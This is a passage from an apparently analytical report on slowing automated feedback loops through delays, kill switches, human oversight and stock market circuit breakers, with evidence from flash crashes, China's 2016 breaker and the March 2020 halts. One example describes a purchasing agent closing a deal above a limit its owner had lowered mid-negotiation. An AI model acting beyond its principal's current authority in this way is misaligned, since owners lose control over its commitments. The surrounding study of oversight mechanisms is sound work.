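### Slowing the loop

Deliberate delays lengthen the cycle time instead. Some exchanges already use short delays called speed bumps. The American exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second so it can update certain prices before fast traders take advantage of old ones.

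Frequent batch auctions go further by changing how exchanges match orders. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, which rewards whoever is first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim propose collecting orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at a single price where supply meets demand. Arriving earlier within the interval would give an order no advantage. Their main aim is to end a wasteful race for speed, but they also expect some gains in stability, because programs would have a fixed period to process the latest prices and firms would have less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed.

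For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, but they don't propose a length. They also suggest clearance periods, which let the owner cancel a deal after the agent has agreed to it. In their example, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000 and corrects the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A clearance period would let the company withdraw.

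The growth formula shows how much extra time each kind of delay provides. The table assumes that a round would take a millisecond without the delay and that every round passes through the delay once.

| Delay | Tenfold rise at a gain of 1.01 | Tenfold rise at a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Speed bump of 350 millionths of a second | 0.31 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
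| Batch auction every tenth of a second | 23 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Batch auction every second | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 seconds |
| Transaction delay of one minute | 3.9 hours | 3.3 minutes |

A speed bump on this scale is far too short to help anyone follow an escalating loop. A batch auction every tenth of a second gives an automatic breaker plenty of time to act but gives a person very little. Only delays of around a minute give people a realistic chance to step in, and even those may not be enough if the loop's gain is high.

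Reid and colleagues expect delays to slow and damp feedback loops, but the damping depends on what the agents can see while they wait. In the parcel marketplace described earlier, shops' agents rush to the cheapest courier until its price rises. Without a delay, the first few bookings raise the price and later agents may go elsewhere. With a one-minute delay, every agent could commit to the same courier before any of them saw the price change, and the surge would be larger. Letting agents reconsider at the end of the delay would reduce this problem.

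Delay can also weaken responses that were keeping a loop stable. In a shower with a long pipe, people turn up the heat while the water is cold, and by the time the hot water arrives they have turned it up too far. Similarly, a trader who buys when prices fall steadies the market less if the order arrives late. If the small-gain condition holds, a fixed delay can't make the loop unstable, because it doesn't amplify the signal. Limits inside each machine and slower interaction therefore work best together.

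### Who pays for going slower

An obvious objection to slower interaction, as to voluntary restraint in general, is that a firm that gives up speed will lose business to one that doesn't. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises a similar concern that AI assistants negotiating for people at very high speed may benefit some people substantially more than others.

In financial markets, though, much of the value of speed comes from being faster than someone else. Cramton and colleagues studied two products that track the same American share index and so should move together. When the price of one jumps, a fast trader can profit by trading the other before its price catches up. These opportunities typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on faster connections, but competition between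 them had not eliminated the profit. If all of them had been slower by the same amount, ordinary investors would have lost very little.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that market designs without races between high-frequency traders would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. The version published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found about one race a minute in each of London's largest shares, most commonly lasting between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. It is hard to see what society gains from races that short. However, Budish worked on both versions and has long argued for batch auctions, so the case would be stronger with more independent estimates.

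A firm that slows down alone loses to faster rivals, so the limit has to bind every firm. The American market access rule does this. JD Supra reported when the SEC adopted it that brokers could no longer offer "naked" access, in which a customer trades under a broker's identifier without passing through the broker's checks. A batch auction is even harder to avoid, because sending an order earlier in the interval gives no advantage. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of restricting AI agents to approved platforms or transaction protocols, which could build in the same delay for all of them.

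Limits inside each machine usually need an outside enforcer, which brings the approach closer to the case for a shared operator. But the enforcer has an easier job than a shared operator, because it applies a known rule to every order and doesn't have to recognise a dangerous loop during a crisis. The approach also needs a market that participants can't easily leave, since traders who dislike a delay may move to a venue without one.

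Some machines can't wait at all. A relay that disconnects a damaged power line has to act within a fraction of a second, or the damage could spread. One compromise is to delay only the actions that escalate and let machines back down immediately. The distinction between escalating and backing down may be fairly clear for weapons, but in markets backing down can cause harm too. If every trader can immediately cancel offers to buy but has to wait to make new ones, buyers may disappear when sellers need them most.

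## The case for keeping people in the decision instead of relying on a stop

Breakers, limits and delays all let machines act without prior human approval. Although an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, some actions, such as a missile strike, can't be undone. Some people therefore want a person to make the most serious decisions from the start.

Danielsson (2025) distinguishes three levels of human involvement in a presentation to bank supervisors, *AI and financial stability*. With a human in the loop, the AI assists and a person makes every decision. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts alone. A circuit breaker that hands control to staff after it trips puts them on the loop at best.

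### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article for Foreign Policy, he compared stock market flash crashes with a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. He developed the argument in a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast and in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The argument has four premises.

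Speed is an advantage, so rivals are under pressure to remove the slow human step before the other side does, even if neither wants to. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Air defences have had automatic modes since the 1980s because crews can't always react to incoming missiles in time. Scharre expects this narrow area of machine control to grow because drone swarms will push defenders to automate, and people who can't supervise everything the machines do will have to trust them. Danielsson describes a similar incentive in a financial crisis, when the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt.

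Another premise is that opposing systems interact in ways nobody has tested. An army can test its own weapons, but not against the enemy's real software. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, a 2020 article for Scientific American, the roboticist Noel Sharkey explains that armies have to keep their algorithms secret because an enemy who knew them could counter them. His example is the two booksellers on Amazon, neither of whom knew the other's pricing rule. If either had known it, they could have predicted the runaway price with simple arithmetic.

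Errors also multiply before anyone can intervene. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a fault in one drone may be present in thousands. A cyberweapon can copy itself, as the Russian NotPetya worm did in 2017 when it spread far beyond Ukraine and, by Scharre's account, caused $10 billion in damage. Sharkey imagines a sensor fault that makes an autonomous tank shoot down an airliner on Russia's border with Europe. In his scenario, 22 minutes later tanks are approaching several capitals and jamming has cut commanders off from their weapons. Jamming is a real problem for any kill switch, because an order to abort needs a working link.

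Finally, a battlefield has no referee. As Scharre puts it, "There's no rough way to call timeout." Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede this problem in their plan for military breakers.

Scharre concludes that people must keep control of escalation, partly because they can follow vague orders. A soldier told to defend himself without starting a war will work out roughly what that means. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models might reason as well as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a warning of five American missiles in 1983. Scharre replied that they might, but that nobody could establish how reliably they would do so. Engineers can test a self-driving car on the roads it will use, but they have no comparable way to test a system meant to recognise a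 surprise nuclear attack.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on the Cold War to reach a similar view of the danger. They expect autonomous weapons to spread and feed an arms race that makes crises less stable.

The flash war argument is weakest for physical attacks, which take time, as Scharre largely concedes. A missile may take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles several hours, and a ground invasion at least days. If each round of retaliation takes 20 minutes and is twice as large as the last, a tenfold escalation takes about 66 minutes. That is very little time for a government, but enough for leaders to call each other. At one round per second, which is conceivable in cyberspace, the same escalation takes 3.3 seconds.

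Autonomy may increase the size of each military response more than its speed. Most drones in Ukraine need their own pilot, while one person could launch a swarm of a hundred. Scharre thinks that war too fast for people to manage is perhaps 30 or 40 years away on land, at sea and in the air, but much closer in cyberspace. He says that history offers no real examples of accidental wars, and he doubts that a collision between drones would start a war unless leaders wanted an excuse for one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the analogy with markets. It is most convincing for cyber conflict and for nuclear alerts, where leaders already have only minutes to decide.

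### When stopping does the harm

A second argument is that even where someone can halt everything, doing so could cause harm. The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities to discuss AI in British finance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members at the February meeting questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions, for example by impeding payments across the financial system.

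The minutes give no further detail, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank's AI system screens every payment for fraud, and staff shut it down because it has started behaving strangely. The bank must then either hold all payments or release them unchecked. If it holds them for an hour, and its systems normally run at 80 percent of capacity, only the remaining 20 percent is free to clear the backlog afterwards, which takes four hours. Meanwhile, businesses waiting for money may miss their own payments, so the halt also affects firms that never used the faulty system.

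In the report's terms, the bank has no safe state to stop in. Danielsson makes the same point about AI in finance generally. A traditional circuit breaker suspends trading, but firms that depend on AI to function can't simply turn it off, and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. He adds that automation can deplete junior risk and operations jobs and so weaken oversight over time. A bank that has lost those staff may have nobody left to do the screening by hand.

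Members also discussed how AI agents may shorten the time between information and action in ways that challenge "traditional escalation and oversight mechanisms". Escalation here means passing a problem up to more senior staff. If a manager needs ten minutes to authorise a kill switch and the damage takes two, even a working switch would come too late. Staff may then feel pressure to make the switch very sensitive, which would cause more false trips.

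These concerns are members' views, not Bank policy, and the minutes cite no case of a kill switch blocking payments. Some members also asked whether AI creates any new market risks compared with older trading algorithms. Elsewhere in the meeting, members suggested that predefined circuit breakers might suit certain higher-risk uses of AI.

The danger of stopping an AI system is a good reason to decide early which tasks to hand over to it, while refusing is still easy. It is a less convincing reason to have a person approve every action afterwards, because payments, for example, would also stop if the person approving them went home.

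### Whether a promised stop invites risk

A third argument is that the promise of a stop encourages people to deploy systems they would otherwise consider too dangerous. This resembles moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

Danielsson suggests that central banks could commit in advance to intervene automatically if prices fell by a set amount. Trading systems that took this into account would have no incentive to pursue strategies that pay off only after a larger fall. He thinks a well-designed trigger would keep moral hazard low, but firms could game a poorly designed one. A trading halt probably creates less moral hazard than this kind of support, because investors who bought recklessly still own the falling shares when trading resumes.

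Military strategy offers a closer parallel in the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war between two states but make smaller conflicts between them more likely. Johnson (2024) describes the paradox in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, but criticises the dominant interpretation. By analogy, generals who trusted a breaker to prevent a catastrophe might take more risks that wouldn't trigger it.

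Danielsson's and Johnson's work supports the argument only indirectly, since neither writes about people who take more risks because an AI system has a stop. Direct evidence would come from tracking how firms or armies change their behaviour after they get a breaker, and comparing them with similar groups that don't get one.

Suppose a breaker catches 90 percent of dangerous loops, all loops are equally harmful, and false trips do no harm. If firms respond by running riskier systems, those systems would have to cause ten times as many loops to cancel the breaker's benefit. If the breaker catches only half, twice as many would be enough. The argument is therefore most worrying when people trust a breaker that doesn't work very well, which is likely if nobody has tested it in a real crisis.

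Human oversight can create the same false confidence as an off switch. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security", because putting a person in front of a machine doesn't automatically reduce the risk. A general might accept a dangerous weapon because it has an off switch, or because an officer has to press a button before it fires.

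### What supporters of stops and limits reply

The most obvious objection is that there are too many decisions. Breeden said of finance that a person can't realistically approve everything an agent does, and the problem is similar in war. Sharkey wants a human expert to judge each attack, and says that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information. At one minute per target, a single officer would need nearly seven days to approve targets for 10,000 drones. Hiring thousands of officers would solve that problem but remove much of the reason for automating.

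Competition may also weaken any promise to keep people involved. Danielsson says a firm's promise to "always have a human in the loop" is usually not credible if removing the human would save a lot of money. The premise that speed gives an advantage is therefore a problem for Scharre's own conclusion. If rivals force each other to remove people, a policy of keeping them needs enforcement, just as a speed limit or a shared breaker does. Scharre acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos but can't easily see how much of a decision an enemy has left to software.

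Supporters of a shared operator can add that putting a person in the loop at each firm doesn't give anyone a view of the whole market. At the consortium's next meeting, according to the Bank of England's June minutes, members distinguished fast contagion, which could unfold within minutes of an outage at a shared provider, from errors that spread slowly across many firms. These slower errors might become visible only when someone compares the firms. Members said a human in the loop may not be practical in all contexts, and suggested using simulated crises more to find out how systems fail. They also proposed clearly defined limits on agents' actions, and one member suggested kill switches in case agents start to drive customers' behaviour on a large scale.

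Human judgement is not necessarily better in a crisis either. Danielsson warns that AI's knowledge will be most limited when people need it most, because it has few crises to learn from. He estimates that one occurs every 43 years, but few bankers have a career that long, so most of them will also have little experience of a crisis.

These replies are strong objections to requiring human approval for every action, but much weaker objections to reserving a few decisions for people. Scharre regards a total ban on autonomous weapons as unrealistic. He would start with an agreement among nuclear powers that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which he calls "a really low bar to clear". Such decisions are rare enough for people to approve each one, although having only minutes to do so is still a problem.

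He also wants "human circuit breakers" for military AI, which would limit how much a system can do before a person must actively allow it to continue. If the person is asleep, confused or cut off by jamming, the machine stops, whereas with an ordinary kill switch it would carry on. European trading firms already have a similar limit on how often an algorithm may repeat a strategy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* likewise combines the approaches, calling for human control over any use of nuclear weapons and for talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

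### What would settle the disagreement

Time is the most important factor. Measuring how fast feedback loops grow in practice, and how long people take to understand them, would show which decisions people can make as events unfold and which they have to make in advance.

The case for an automatic stop also depends on how much harm the stop itself does. It would be much stronger if market halts and power grid disconnections usually did more good than harm, and if breakers rarely missed a dangerous loop. Evidence that operators routinely take more risk once they have a breaker would weaken it. In war, the case for a stop depends on whether enemies can agree on one and check that the other side has obeyed it. The case for keeping people in the decision fails if the officer or trader nearly always approves what the machine recommends, including when it is wrong.

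## Do trading halts calm a market?

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since 1988, so they offer some of the best evidence on whether a stop imposed by the operator of a shared system does more good than harm. Very short pauses seem to help when buyers have briefly disappeared, although the best-known example is a single afternoon in 2010. Halts that close a whole market after a large fall have a weaker record, and China dropped its version after four trading days.

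### How American halts work

The United States has two main kinds of automatic trading halt. One, the market-wide breaker, compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 percent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same time limit |
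| 20 percent | Trading ends for the day |

These thresholds date from 2013, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) has equivalent limits for futures on the index. Traders use these contracts to bet on the index's future level or to insure against a fall. In the overnight session, the price of the futures can rise or fall by at most 5 percent.

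The other kind, called limit up-limit down, applies to single stocks. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes the rules as they stood in 2020. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5, 10 or 20 percent wide on each side for most stocks, wider for the lowest-priced ones, and doubled around the open and the close. No trade can take place outside the band. If the price doesn't move back inside it within 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

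This moving average can miss a slow slide, as can the dynamic reference price in ESMA's draft rules. A stock that lost 4 percent every five minutes would stay inside a 5 percent band and still be down 39 percent after an hour. The market-wide breaker uses a fixed reference, so it would catch such a slide if enough large stocks were falling.

A halt normally ends with a reopening auction, which works like one round of a batch auction and sets a single price for all the orders that traders enter during the pause. Suppose buyers have bid for 100 shares at $100, another 100 at $99, and so on down. In ordinary trading, someone who sells 1,000 shares at once drives the price down to $91. A pause helps only if more buyers come forward. If they bid for another 900 shares at $99, the auction can sell all 1,000 at $99.

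### From Black Monday to the first halts

The idea of trading halts goes back to 19 October 1987, when, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mad March* (2020), the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force, the Brady Commission, investigated. *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets* quotes the commission's finding that selling pressure in futures had spread to shares through index arbitrage, in which traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other. The commission recommended a circuit breaker covering both markets, and the exchanges introduced one in 1988.

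There was already some reason for doubt. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses, as *Critical Market Crashes* points out. (Three countries don't prove much, since their markets differed from others in many ways.)

The US stock market's circuit breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5 percent, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). Prices fell quickly after trading resumed. At 3:30 p.m. the Dow was down 550 points, or roughly 7 percent, and the second threshold closed the market for the day. Prices steadied the next morning. Regulators then replaced the point thresholds with percentages and required much larger falls to trigger a halt.

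### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Thirteen years later, American shares and futures crashed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini, the most important futures contract.

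Traders were already nervous that afternoon and had placed fewer orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in roughly thirteen and a half minutes, or some 2,600 a minute. At the average market volume of the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts a minute, its 9 percent share would have been only 530. It sold faster because volume had risen, and its own sales added to that volume. Firms that bought contracts and quickly resold them raised the count again. But for each contract the program sold to lead it to sell one more through this loop alone, each would have had to change hands about eleven times within the next minute, so other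 sellers almost certainly contributed.

The fast traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers could absorb very little of this. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, an amount the program could have sold in under two and a half minutes. Other traders bought futures while selling shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market much as the Brady Commission had described.

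By 2:45:28 p.m. the remaining bids covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's number and about as many as the program was selling every 24 seconds. At that moment CME's own breaker tripped and stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can set off the next. Unlike the breakers described above, CME's checked whether a cascade of stop orders would move the price more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, beyond its current level, so it could trip before the cascade happened.

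Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop orders. By 3:08 p.m., futures were almost back to their earlier level, and most shares had recovered too.

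### What the five-second pause proves

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally". CME was describing its own product, but the price did reach its low for the day at the moment the breaker tripped, according to IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry. The recovery began even though the program had sold less than half of what it was set to sell. This fits the explanation that the market was briefly short of buyers and the pause gave them time to arrive. Few people can assess a crash and enter an order in five seconds, so most of the new bids presumably came from other machines.

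This kind of breaker trips when bids are scarcest, which may also be when prices are about to turn anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the pause during the 2010 flash crash caused the recovery. Researchers also don't fully agree on what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the usual link between E-mini futures and a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down. If so, restoring that link might have mattered as much as the pause.

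The 2010 flash crash is better evidence about which markets a halt needs to cover than about whether halts calm trading. A pause in futures trading did not prevent absurd prices in hundreds of securities that traded elsewhere. The market-wide breaker never tripped because it required too large a fall in the Dow. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) records a consensus that it should have tripped. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and tied them to the S&P 500 instead.

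For single stocks, exchanges first used a rule that halted trading for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In a presentation for a Wharton research centre, Moise (2023) explains that large stocks halted too often and that mistaken trades caused some of the halts. The reopening auctions also worked badly. Price bands replaced the rule from 2013. They block mistaken trades, so a single wrong order no longer needs to halt trading in the stock.

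### Too many halts in August 2015

The bands performed worst on the morning of 24 August 2015. Share prices had been falling around the world, and S&P 500 futures hit their own lower limit before the American stock market opened. In the first fifteen minutes of trading, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 percent below their previous close, according to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

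Exchange-traded funds were affected most. These funds hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Their prices usually stay close to the value of the basket because professional traders buy the fund and sell the shares inside it when the fund costs less than the basket, and do the reverse when it costs more. To do that, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade both the fund and the shares.

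InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that on that morning in 2015, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that exchange-traded funds held. The funds were already trading, and their prices collapsed. The SEC counted 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Each of these products was halted more than three times on average, which meant at least a quarter of an hour without trading. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some funds had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

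Each safeguard worked roughly as its designers intended, but together they did harm. A delay in trading the shares left the funds without a reliable price, and a halt in a fund then locked out the traders who could have corrected its price. The exchanges also followed different procedures, which the law firm Katten lists among the issues that the SEC note raised.

But the missing share prices can't explain everything. InvestmentNews reports that a large fund holding Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on time. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts. In July 2016 the exchanges changed the method for setting the bands' first reference price of the day, because most of the halts had hit securities without a trade in the opening auction.

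### China's four-day breaker

China's market-wide breaker lasted even less time than its critics expected. The securities regulator introduced it at the start of January 2016, after Chinese shares had fallen steeply in 2015. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the breaker's first day, the index hit both thresholds. Chen and colleagues note that after trading restarted, the index fell from the first threshold to the second in only seven minutes. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

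Two features of the design look bad in hindsight. The threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause, so anyone still holding shares at the restart had a strong reason to sell at once. In the United States, the gaps between successive thresholds are six and seven points. The first threshold was also too low for such a volatile market. Suppose daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the size of a typical move) of 2.5 percent. A fall of 5 percent or more then happens on about one day in 44. If the standard deviation is half as large, it happens about once in 126 years. Real markets have far more extreme days than a bell curve implies, but the comparison shows that a threshold that rarely trips in a calm market can trip often in a volatile one.

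Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed the market's adjustment to news, and contributed to more volatility and speculation. Two days in one market is a small sample, and a panic was probably under way already. Still, a seven-minute fall from one threshold to the next is what one would expect if the breaker itself was driving the selling.

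### The magnet effect

As prices fall towards the threshold that triggers a halt, traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt sell before it, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The breaker raises the loop gain just as the danger grows, because each fall in price prompts more selling than it would without the breaker.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang's model shows how this can happen even if nobody panics. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. Each group knows the other's opinion but isn't swayed by it. The optimists borrow to buy more shares and adjust their holdings continuously as news arrives. Without a breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by each group's wealth.

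If the market has a breaker, it closes for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a set percentage. The optimists can't sell during the closure if bad news arrives, and anyone with borrowed money could lose more than they own. The optimists must therefore pay off their debts before trading stops by selling their shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a price they consider fair. The price at closure then depends on the pessimists alone, however little wealth they have.

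For example, suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90. If the optimists hold nine-tenths of the wealth, the normal price is $99, and the breaker pulls it towards $90, a gap of $9. If the two groups are equally rich, the normal price is $95 and the gap is only $5. The effect is therefore strongest when pessimists hold little of the wealth, which was an unexpected result. Optimists can anticipate this and start selling earlier, so the price is lower and more volatile well before it reaches the threshold.

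The model implies that regulators will underestimate how often a breaker will trip if they choose its threshold by checking how often past prices would have crossed it. Those prices come from a market without the breaker. Regulators may then set the threshold too close to current prices, as China arguably did.

The paper's model also has limits. The 2017 version assumes a market with no panics, faulty programs or shortage of information, so a breaker has nothing to fix and can only reduce investors' welfare. The basic model keeps the market closed until the end of the day, which is much harsher than a pause of 15 minutes or five seconds. In the model, a closer threshold also makes moderate daily price ranges more common but very large ones less likely, which could protect investors whose lenders would otherwise force them to sell at the lowest prices.

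The published version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) is less one-sided, and finds that a breaker can make investors better or worse off. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt is harmful if investors trade mainly to share risk, but useful if many of them are speculating irrationally.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trades of E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as this distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and large falls became more likely than large rises. These patterns match the model. But a market that has already fallen 6 percent is usually volatile with or without a breaker, so it is hard to separate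 fear of the halt from fear of whatever caused the fall.

### Four halts in March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic provided the best chance to test all this. The American market-wide breaker had tripped on only one day in its first 32 years, but it tripped on four days in March 2020: the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The first three halts came within five minutes of the opening and the last around midday, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. There were also about 816 halts in single stocks on 16 March.

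The market never reached the 13 percent threshold, so the rush that followed China's first halts did not recur. But prices didn't bounce back as they had in 2010. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports that the S&P 500 ended 9 March down 7.6 percent and 12 March down 9.5 percent, so on both days it closed below the level at which trading had halted. The pandemic was real news about what companies were worth, and a 15-minute pause couldn't change that.

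Two studies looked at trading around the halts in detail, and they partly disagree.

| Study | Comparison | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| *Circuit breakers and market quality* | Shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500, before and after each halt | Calmer returns, lower trading costs and less selling pressure after the halt; less aggressive trading just before it |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | The change at the halts against the change in a comparison group | More volatility and wider spreads right after reopening; more trading, and more buying of the worst-hit shares |

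The spread is the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept, and it is a large part of the cost of trading.

*Circuit breakers and market quality* comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association with an interest in the answer. In the press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the federation's chief executive concludes that the American breakers "are designed adequately". The finding that traders held back just before the halts is direct evidence against the magnet effect, and supporters of Chen's model need to explain it. The evidence is weaker, though, because three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening. That left little time to observe a rush to sell, and many traders may have had no time to react. Markets also tend to settle after the opening on any day, so comparing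 the first few minutes with a later period would probably show some improvement even without a halt.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. This should remove the usual effects of a market opening. A comparison group is hard to find, however, because a market-wide halt stops trading in all American shares at once. The study concludes that the halts helped overall, although trading was rougher immediately afterwards.

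Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the magnet model, takes a third view. He told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, the halts were false trips, because the 7 percent fall that the breaker correctly detected wasn't a runaway loop.

The halts of March 2020 seem to have done little lasting harm and may have done a little good. Four halts during one crisis are too few to support a stronger conclusion, especially since three of them happened at almost the same time of day.

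### Features that seem to help

Short pauses have a clear advantage in theory. Investors rush to sell before a halt because they don't want to be stuck with shares while news arrives, and a short halt leaves them stuck for less time. However, the risk shrinks more slowly than the length of the halt, because if prices move randomly, the typical price change grows with the square root of time. The table assumes a very volatile market, with a typical move of 5 percent over a full trading day of six and a half hours.

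| Length of halt | Typical change in value during the halt |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.07 percent |
| 5 minutes | 0.57 percent |
| 15 minutes | 0.98 percent |
| 6 hours (the rest of the day) | 4.8 percent |

Hardly anyone would sell in a hurry to avoid a risk of 0.07 percent, but many would to avoid one of nearly 5 percent. This may be why the threat of a full closure did so much damage in China. A five-second pause is too short for most people to use, so it suits a brief shortage of orders better than a crisis in which investors need to call their clients or find cash.

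Coordination between venues matters at least as much. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, describes overnight sessions in March 2020 when S&P 500 futures had reached their 5 percent limit but a fund tracking the same index could still trade. It reports that the two prices differed by more than 2 percent and that trading volume fell by nearly 90 percent. Optiver makes money by trading such products and would like the futures to stay open, but its complaint matches what happened in 2010 and 2015, when one market stopped and closely related ones carried on. Even after the halts that covered the whole stock market in March 2020, exchanges reopened at different times.

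A halt in one stock may also protect others. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspensions may not improve trading in the suspended stock but help stop poor conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied halts across the European Union for ESMA, using data on 10,000 financial instruments from April to December 2016, a period that included Britain's vote to leave the EU. *Study finds circuit breakers help curb wild trading* (Langton, 2020) reports that volatility was lower after these halts but spreads were wider, which made trading more expensive for investors. This evidence is broader than that from the four American halts, and it concerns single instruments, which an operator can halt without closing the rest of the market.

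Restarting trading needs as much care as halting it. CME's five-second pause ended with the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, which gave new buyers a fair chance to set the price. The early American halts for single stocks had poor auctions, and in August 2015 some funds halted again within minutes of reopening. If the shares a fund holds still have no price after five minutes, an operator should probably extend the pause.

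Chen also recommends changing the trip condition to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a price fall alone could reflect either panic or bad news. CME's check for cascading stop orders is a simple version of this. The disadvantage is that a more complicated test might surprise traders, who can easily understand and predict a fixed percentage. Winkelmann (2025) describes the same trade-off. Simple, transparent rules are appealing, but they keep prices from reflecting real news immediately.

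### Evidence that could settle the dispute

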